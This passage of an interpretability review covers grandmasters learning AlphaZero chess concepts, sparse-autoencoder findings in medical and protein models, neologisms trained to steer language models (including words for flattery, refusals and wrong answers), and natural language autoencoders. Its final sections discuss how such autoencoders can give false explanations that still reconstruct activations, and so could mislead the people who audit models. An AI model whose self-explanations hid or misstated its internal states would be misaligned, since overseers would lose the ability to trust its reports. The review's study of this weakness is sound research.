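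The novelty filter measures what happens in games, not what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it. A direction could also combine familiar ideas in proportions unusual in human games. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, and count it as new if it applies them in unfamiliar kinds of positions. They chose a numerical test partly because any description in words would make a concept sound like something people already know.

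### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

All four players were current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts that no other player studied. In phase 1, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3, they tried to solve four new puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

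| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's change as +6, which would be correct if the score were 7 of 16. Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

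The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. Checking this would require the scores for each concept, and the researchers withheld individual results to protect the players' privacy.

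A bigger problem is that the grandmaster experiment had no control group. Some student networks were trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might teach a player to distrust the natural move and look for something stranger, which would help with any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, and reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. That is reasonable, but the student networks trained on prototypes also got better at positions unrelated to the concept.

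Other researchers have run controlled experiments on teaching chess. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used two basic tactics, forks and pins, to compare useful explanations with placebo explanations and with none at all. Four world champions were too few to split usefully into groups, but Schut and colleagues could have given each player some phase 3 puzzles from a concept that player had not studied. If scores on those puzzles had risen just as much, this would probably have meant the players had learned a general habit.

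### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one of the published puzzles, White must choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moves a bishop to the square e3, which brings a piece into play and helps control the centre, as chess teachers recommend. AlphaZero moves the same bishop two squares further, to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

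That pawn lets White sacrifice the queen later. In one possible continuation, Black castles and, after some exchanges in the centre, moves a knight to g4 while White's queen is under attack. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen. Black takes the queen with a bishop, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. But White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its starting square, White would be losing.

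Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Players normally avoid such sacrifices. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the two puzzles have roughly this in common: White uses short-term threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term or preventive goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They warn that this description may not fully capture the concept, and admit that it isn't obvious what unites the examples. They also compared the direction with those for known concepts, and found links to "space" (how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces.

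Chess players know all the words in this description, but it would fit many games that have nothing to do with AlphaZero. It resembles the overly broad labels that language models write for latents. The researchers could have tested the description by giving it to other grandmasters instead of the examples and seeing whether they solved more puzzles.

The researchers suggest describing another concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In the example, most players would keep attacking Black's king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers say such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

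### Learning a concept without a definition

If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned to apply them before anyone had a word or a definition for them. People learn many ordinary concepts this way. A child can recognise dogs without being able to define "dog", and chess teachers often collect puzzles on one theme and let students work out the idea.

A page of puzzles with their solutions is a finite text. If it enables a reader to handle new positions, it conveys the concept as the description claim requires. But it leaves out what the examples have in common, so it doesn't support the claim that the concept can be built from simpler meanings. It also depends heavily on the reader, because four puzzles fit any number of rules, and a grandmaster uses experience to exclude most of them. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only people at the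 limits of human chess knowledge could learn the concepts, and they say that other players might need a different kind of teaching. Riemer's point that definitions have to use what the reader already knows applies to examples too.

The experiment also didn't test whether the players could recognise when a concept applied, because every puzzle in phase 3 used one they had just studied. A player who saw the concept in every position would have done well on this test and badly in real games. A fuller test would include positions where the natural move is best.

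Go offers broader evidence that people can learn from a program's play. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that after superhuman programs appeared, human players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. This didn't require anyone to extract a direction from a network. The players had many games to learn from, but the result doesn't show which concepts, if any, they acquired.

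Examples are also a slow way to share a concept, since two people who have learned it still can't easily refer to it in conversation. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for such concepts.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

This experiment was much easier in chess than it would be in other fields. AlphaZero is so strong that researchers can treat its move as the correct answer, and they can test whether an idea works by playing games. Most fields have nothing similar, but in medicine researchers can at least check whether a model's feature predicts disease in new patients.

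In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, Prima Mente's 7-billion-parameter model. Pleiades learned from human DNA sequences and from methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and found that nine latents accounted for most of the model's success at detecting Alzheimer's. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the fragments.

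This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. To test the idea without the large model, the researchers calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They selected 11 of these 2,478 numbers for a simple classifier, using data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The classifier scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar classifiers based on methylation or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54.

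Because the study included so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.56 to 0.95. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. The same caution applies to AlphaZero's concepts, but a researcher can test those by playing out the moves.

The discovery needed no new vocabulary, since "fragment length" is two ordinary words. Biologists already knew how to measure fragment length, but people didn't know it might matter for Alzheimer's. A model can therefore teach people something new even when all its relevant features are easy to describe, so a surprising result is not evidence of an indescribable concept.

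Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied SAEs to abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results on a larger scale. Of 4,285 latents, 397 predicted at least one of 141 later diagnoses, and most of the associations also appeared in patients from another hospital system. Radiologists had not consistently documented nearly half of the predictive features found in the scans. They may still have had the concepts, since a radiologist can notice something, have a word for it and not think it worth writing down.

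### Protein features that no database names

Protein language models are a better place to look for concepts that people lack. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than from human writing. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained an SAE on one such model, adding a loss term that encourages latents to be active on neighbouring amino acids. They found 6,421 latents that respond to short, continuous stretches of protein. The standard database of short functional patterns, which biologists compile from experiments, has about 350 entries.

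Not all of the other latents are discoveries. About 400 of the SAE's latents respond almost exclusively to a single amino acid, and different latents can capture nearly the same pattern. Databases are also incomplete, so a latent may lack a match only because nobody has recorded a pattern that biologists would recognise. For this reason, *RumiFold* (2026) treats its match rates as lower bounds. It reports that 13.7% of the latents for one protein model matched a known annotation, compared with 1.1% for an untrained version. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that 41% to 55% of latents in models of single cells had no match in the databases it used. Nearly all of these were active alongside latents that did have a match, but the groups of latents active together were so broad that this was almost inevitable.

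A language model can write a sentence describing any feature that lacks a label. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, and GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all of them. As with the word list for images, some of these descriptions may be inaccurate.

Another option is to use a different vocabulary. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried to use the local shape of a protein to predict where each latent is active. They described shape with 44 measurements, including how sharply the protein's backbone bends and twists. In the final layer they studied, shape was significantly related to 94% of the latents, compared with 68% for database labels applied to individual amino acids, though a significant relation can still be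 weak. Shape also distinguished latents that shared the same database label, and removing some of these latents changed the model's predictions about which parts of the protein touch, in the direction that the shape descriptions suggested.

Hou and colleagues describe their patterns with tables showing how likely each amino acid is at each of five positions. One pair of latents, for example, favours the sequence "LPLP", where each letter is an amino acid. Such a table can help a reader predict where a latent will be active in a new protein, but biologists would still have to find out in the laboratory what the pattern does for the protein.

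## New words for concepts that models have and people do not

People have many concepts they have no words for, so a protein feature that no database names may still be easy to describe. Even so, some AI researchers want to coin words for what models represent. This is the opposite of Wierzbicka's approach, because it adds words instead of building everything from 65 meanings.

### More concepts than words

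In *The Mapping Between the Mental and the Public Lexicon*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) argue that people have many times more concepts than their language has words. They use "concept" to mean something like a permanent file in memory that a person can use on different occasions. Most English speakers probably have a concept that covers both uncles and aunts, since they know a good deal about their parents' siblings in general, but English has no single word for it.

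Their main argument is about how people understand each other. Peter asks Mary whether she wants to go to the cinema, and she answers, "I'm tired." Being slightly tired is no reason to stay at home, so Peter takes her to mean that she is tired enough not to want to go. He can reply "Come on, you're not that tired!" without denying that she is tired. The word is only a clue to the concept she has in mind, and Peter infers the rest. If he later recognises the same kind of tiredness in Mary or someone else, he has a concept with no word of its own.

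Sperber and Wilson also compare how fast words and concepts accumulate. Many people have to coordinate to establish a new word, and Sperber and Wilson guess that most communities in history established fewer than a dozen a year. One person might form a few new concepts a day, or about a thousand a year. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for words to accumulate faster than concepts.

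*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) shows that people can share a category that has no name, such as "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. It compared nine categories that people would make up for some purpose, or rarely think of, with nine familiar ones, such as fruit and furniture. Twenty people wrote down the first four examples they thought of for each category. Together, they produced an average of 37 different examples for each unfamiliar category and 20 for each familiar one. But when other people rated how typical the examples were, they agreed about equally well on both kinds, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.56 for the unfamiliar categories and 0.50 for the familiar ones.

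So a concept that has no word can still be described. However, Barsalou started with the descriptions, whereas an interpretability researcher has to start with the examples. Someone who saw only "children, dog, stereo, blanket" might never think of a fire. The passages that activate a latent could look just as random to a labeller who didn't know what the latent was for.

### Why coin words for models?

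*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) published at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even when they seem to share a concept. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and people still can't explain why. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the difference to grow as models become better than people at more tasks.

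Superhuman performance is weaker evidence of new concepts than it seems, because a model can also outperform people by using familiar concepts better, as the model for detecting Alzheimer's disease did with fragment length. AlphaZero's chess concepts are stronger evidence, though still uncertain.

In their view, a useful new word should be neither too specific nor too general. People would almost never use a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" conveys very little. A new word should also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", and the people it is meant for should be able to learn it.

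A new word can also discourage researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked positive and negative sentiment fairly well. Calling it the "sentiment neuron" suggests that the model has the human concept, while a new word would remind people to look for differences between the two.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, but they argue that the description could be long and cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time one mentions a house. This is a good reason to coin words for convenience, but it doesn't support the much stronger claim in their paper's title that people can't understand AI with the words they have.

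### Words for length, variety and quality

To show that the idea could work, the researchers taught new words to Gemma, a Google language model. One word replaced "ensure" in requests like "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words." The unmodified model never met the length requirements on the test questions, but many answers did when the request used the new word. The request still stated the required length in ordinary English, so the new word added something like "and really do it".

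Another word asked for variety. The researchers tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. If the guesses are random, the chance of finding the right number within n guesses is

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

This is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Gemma guessed 5 and 7 far more often than other numbers, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

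Both words taught the model a human concept, whereas a third was meant to teach people Gemma's concept of a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word to favour the highest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. Answers to the two kinds of request averaged 3.8 and 3.2 on Gemma's own five-point scale. The word helped the researchers explore Gemma's preferences, but they could state what they found, that Gemma gives refusals low scores, in ordinary English.

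### Training a word while the model stays fixed

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on more concepts. They added one token to the model's vocabulary and started its embedding vector as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate" or "single". Training changed only this vector, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent.

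Each training example contains a question followed by "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word. It also contains a preferred answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer in the model's usual style. Let r⁺ be the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, and r⁻ the change for the rejected answer. In simplified notation, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) − log σ(βr⁺)

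The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, r⁺ and r⁻ are both zero and the loss is 1.39. Suppose β is 0.2. If training raises r⁺ to 10 and lowers r⁻ to −5, the loss falls to 0.18. If training leaves r⁺ at zero and lowers r⁻ to −15, the difference is again 15, but the loss falls only to 0.74. The second term therefore prevents training from reaching a low loss just by making the usual answer unlikely.

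The researchers taught Gemma 3 4B words for seven simple concepts, using 700 questions with three answers each, and tested it on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers each word closed. Six of the seven words closed between 95% and 105% of the gap, while the word for long answers closed only 36%.

### Asking the model to define the word

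Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the words meant, a method they call *self-verbalization*. They used twelve prompts, such as one asking it to describe "~ responses", and supplied the first few words of each reply. For the word trained on wrong answers, one reply was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the replies into a single instruction.

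To test this definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the gap again, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. They also asked for one-word synonyms and tested them the same way.

| Concept | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
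| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions worked almost as well as the words, even though training included no descriptions of the concepts. But a definition can pass this test without meaning the same as the word. The definition for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, yet its advice is to reply with a random word or a string of characters. The training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or otherwise flawed, not gibberish, but a judge that scores only how wrong an answer is will give both high scores. The scores for explications in semantic primes had the same weakness.

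The definition for "like" may also come partly from Gemini. The researchers suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma used "like" in its replies and added this to the summary.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers had first specified all seven concepts in English, with instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." The test therefore shows that a model can often recover a description people already had, but not that it can explain a concept they lack.

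Another of their words came closer to an unfamiliar concept. They trained it on answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. "Answers to which Gemini assigns a high probability" describes the concept, but the description is hard to apply without access to Gemini because it leaves out what the answers have in common.

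### "Lack" and other odd synonyms

In an early experiment, researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the reply had looked like a failure. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Using "lack" also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

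Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, meaning words that people would consider unrelated but that have a similar effect on models. "Lack" is a mild case, since a person might guess that a "lack answer" leaves most things out. "Tiny" is stranger, since asking for a "tiny" answer closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers. Asking for a "record" answer left the number of sentences almost unchanged, so an odd request alone doesn't produce the effect.

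A blog post about this research, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, suggests that "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. But measured by number of sentences, the more natural synonym "statement" worked better than "lack", closing 86% of the gap compared with about 65%.

Some of these synonyms may simply reflect the word each embedding started from, more than the meaning it acquired in training. The embedding for the word about using "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". But the starting word can't explain all of the synonyms, because the word for long answers also started as "accurate",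 and its synonyms included "lengthy" and "extensive".

### Using a word without being able to define it

Newer results give more reason to doubt the definitions. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained words for harmful behaviours as part of a method for keeping users from triggering them. They tested three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and each word's embedding started as a copy of "thing". They then asked the models 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym of the word for reckless sports advice:

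| Model | Some of its most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen | "imbalance" (24), "slight" (6), "risky" (4), "careless" (3) |
| Gemma | "understand" (30), "lied" (19), "succeed" (14) |
| OLMo | "entity" (20), "object" (16), "thing" (8) |

Only Qwen's answers had much to do with recklessness, while OLMo's were close to the starting word. Yet all three models nearly always judged correctly whether a piece of advice showed the concept. So a model can apply a word correctly without being able to define it, as a person can.

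A word can also control a model's answers without working as a name for a concept. In a pilot study with two smaller models, Africa and Holmes trained some words only through requests like "Give me a ~ answer." In 11 of 12 cases, the models did not reliably recognise the concept in new examples or compare how strongly two examples showed it. Words trained through questions about examples passed these tests in 17 of 18 runs. Hewitt and colleagues had trained their main set of words with only the "Give me a ~ answer" request, so those words may control answers more than they name concepts.

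Varied training also seems to help words combine. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The second word closed 69% of the gap when used alone, but only 23% when the prompt also asked for a short answer. Plain English instructions did better, closing 86%. Hewitt and colleagues found that two words used together scored 52% on average when trained with one sentence pattern and 76% when trained with many. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained each word alongside various other skills and found that models could then combine words learned separately.

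New words can also follow ordinary grammar. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a small model that learned embeddings for "[wug]" and "[wugs]". In most of the published examples, the model wrote the singular after "one" and the plural after a larger number.

When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe answers for children, it sometimes used the made-up words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new token rather than names for concepts that English lacks.

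### Do coined words explain anything?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A coined word alone is no more informative than an index number like "A/1/3450". Its advantage is that people can use it in a sentence, add "extremely" or "not", and see how the model's answers change. They are then learning from examples, as the grandmasters did, rather than from the word itself.

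People may also attach their own meaning to a coined word, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because they do the same with ordinary words. Sperber and Wilson note that two people can disagree about what counts as being tired and still understand each other. They compare most conversation to strolling together rather than marching in step. If the difference matters, one person can ask what the other means.

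Asking a model what a word means is less reliable, as the definitions of the word for reckless advice show. People can also reuse a word in another conversation, but a learned embedding normally works only in the model that learned it, so researchers would have to train the word again for each new model and check whether it still meant the same thing.

The number of words needed is a bigger problem. At a dozen new words a year, a community would need more than 500 years to name the short protein patterns that Hou and colleagues found alone, and SAEs for large language models can have millions of latents. Specialists can learn new terms much faster than a whole community adopts them, and nobody would have to know every term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect only broadly useful words to survive. This is a reasonable answer for people who want to discuss a model's most important concepts,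 but it leaves nearly all of the model's features unnamed.

Chemists can name millions of compounds because systematic names have parts. A chemist who has never seen 2-methylpropane can work out its structure from the name. Naming features this way would require a reliable method of breaking them into parts, so coining a large vocabulary doesn't avoid the problem of decomposition.

### Terms that come with a practice

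Scientists and other specialists often coin words, and learners can usually understand them because they learn much more than the word. In chess, a "pin" is an attack on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim note that players developed such terms by playing or watching games together and discussing them many times. A student who learns the term also sees typical positions, tries to create pins and learns how to escape them.

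An experiment by Berthon and colleagues suggests that something similar is true of language models. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The researchers gave several models three worked examples and a new problem. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved the answers more than adding a description of the rule. For XNOR, which gives 1 when the bits are the same, neither the name nor a description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in recent text, so the models had probably seen it in many more explanations and exercises. Two terms are too few to show that frequency is the reason, but the result fits the idea that a technical term is useful because of what a reader has already learned to do with it.

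Words coined for a model's concepts have no history of use among people, so someone who sees one for the first time knows only its spelling. To teach the word, researchers would need to supply examples, near misses and a test of whether someone has understood it. In the experiments with Gemma, the model got 2,100 training examples for each simple concept.

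## Describing activations in whole paragraphs

Researchers can train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English instead of coining a word for each concept. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), one model writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic, which also uses it in safety audits, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar system.

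A label describes one latent, which may be active on thousands of different tokens. An NLA writes a text, called an *explanation*, that covers everything the model represents at one layer for one token.

### From activation to text and back

The first model, the *verbalizer*, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, and includes a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer generates an explanation as usual. The second model, the *reconstructor*, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a simple learned formula turns its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

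Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation h, scaled to length 1, and the estimate ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

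As with an SAE, the loss doesn't measure whether a description is true or readable. A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never seen one there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated passages and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the point where each broke off. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even though the FVE was rising.

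Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. Each doubling of the training time added roughly the same amount to the FVE, which reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

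### Rabbits, mice and French translations

Two models trained together might develop a private code that only looks like English. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, as expected if the details carry information. So the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the meaning of the explanations, not their exact wording.

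The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. In that explanation, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

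With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

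This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment used an edit that didn't name the answer. Opus 4.6's instructions implied that even numbers earned a reward. When a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common.

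Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this activation affects the model's choice. But they point out that the same edit could change the answer whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Chalmers had a similar doubt about the "sycophancy" latent.

### True themes and invented details

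Explanations often contain *confabulations*, false claims that sound plausible. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model split explanations into separate claims and check them against the source text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about people and other named things, and 24% of claims about specific details. One explanation correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and give individual details less weight.

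In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. One judge checked each claim in an explanation against the source text. Another saw only the explanation and had to choose the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Correct continuation chosen |
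|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can therefore be mostly wrong and still make the source text easy to recognise. One passage gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly identifies the topic as a real name, but gives the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

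Checking claims against the text can also make an explanation look worse than it is. At the line break in the couplet, the explanation gives "rabbit" as the final token, although the line ends with "it". This is false about the text, but it conveys the rhyme that the model was apparently planning. Some confabulations may therefore describe the model's expectations accurately even though they are false about the text. Others are probably just errors, and researchers have no direct record of the model's expectations to check the explanations against.

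Explanations can also reveal information that the model fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess facts such as an essay writer's native language. For nearly every wording of the question, the model guessed more accurately when given explanations of its own activations than when given the essay itself.

### Starting from false descriptions

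The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write descriptions that are mostly reasonable. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested what happens if the descriptions are false by training one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. One false summary, of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee believable explanations.

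| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the source text. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE but left the second NLA with about a tenth as many plausible claims. It also made the first NLA less accurate. Similarly, when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE.

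False explanations may work so well partly because they contain a little truth. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and these words are very informative. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

The falsehoods may also follow a pattern. If passages about Latin American crafts regularly lead to claims about Portuguese ones, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese" as a sign of "Latin American".

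Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. Take any NLA and swap "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur in its explanations. Then have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. Every reconstruction is the same as before, but a person reading the explanations now gets the wrong animal. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any reversible way of exchanging texts, then doing V, σ, the reverse of σ and R in turn gives the same result as V and R alone:

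R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

So even an FVE of 1 doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such swaps, and the paraphrase and translation tests suggest that it mostly doesn't. Denamganaï also allows that truth and reconstruction might go together in the NLAs people actually train. But in the Qwen experiment they did not go together after real training, though only because someone set out to cause this.

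The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in the original recipe, so its results may not hold for larger models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE, 0.61, but a much larger share of true claims, although the two groups judged claims differently. Lek and colleagues used one judge for all their models and found fewer unsupported claims at 27 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but no further improvement at 70 billion. Other factors matter too, since their own retrained NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had 83.7% unsupported claims instead of 92.6%. A large model might recover from a false start or be even better at decoding falsehoods, and the small model's results can't show which. But the proof applies to models of any size, so evidence that a large model's explanations are true would have to come from something other than its FVE.

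### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation it should rebuild. In their example, an explanation contains two claims, that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to identify the activation, the second can be false without reducing the FVE.

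They compare this with an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. The length of a particular bar in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but "metre" did not mean "the length of that bar". Similarly, an explanation might identify the right activation through something that usually accompanies it.

This goes too far if it implies that the reconstructor never uses claims about what the model is doing. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the reconstruction and then the rhyme, so the reconstructor was using the planned rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this and suggest a test. If changing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, the FVE doesn't support that claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

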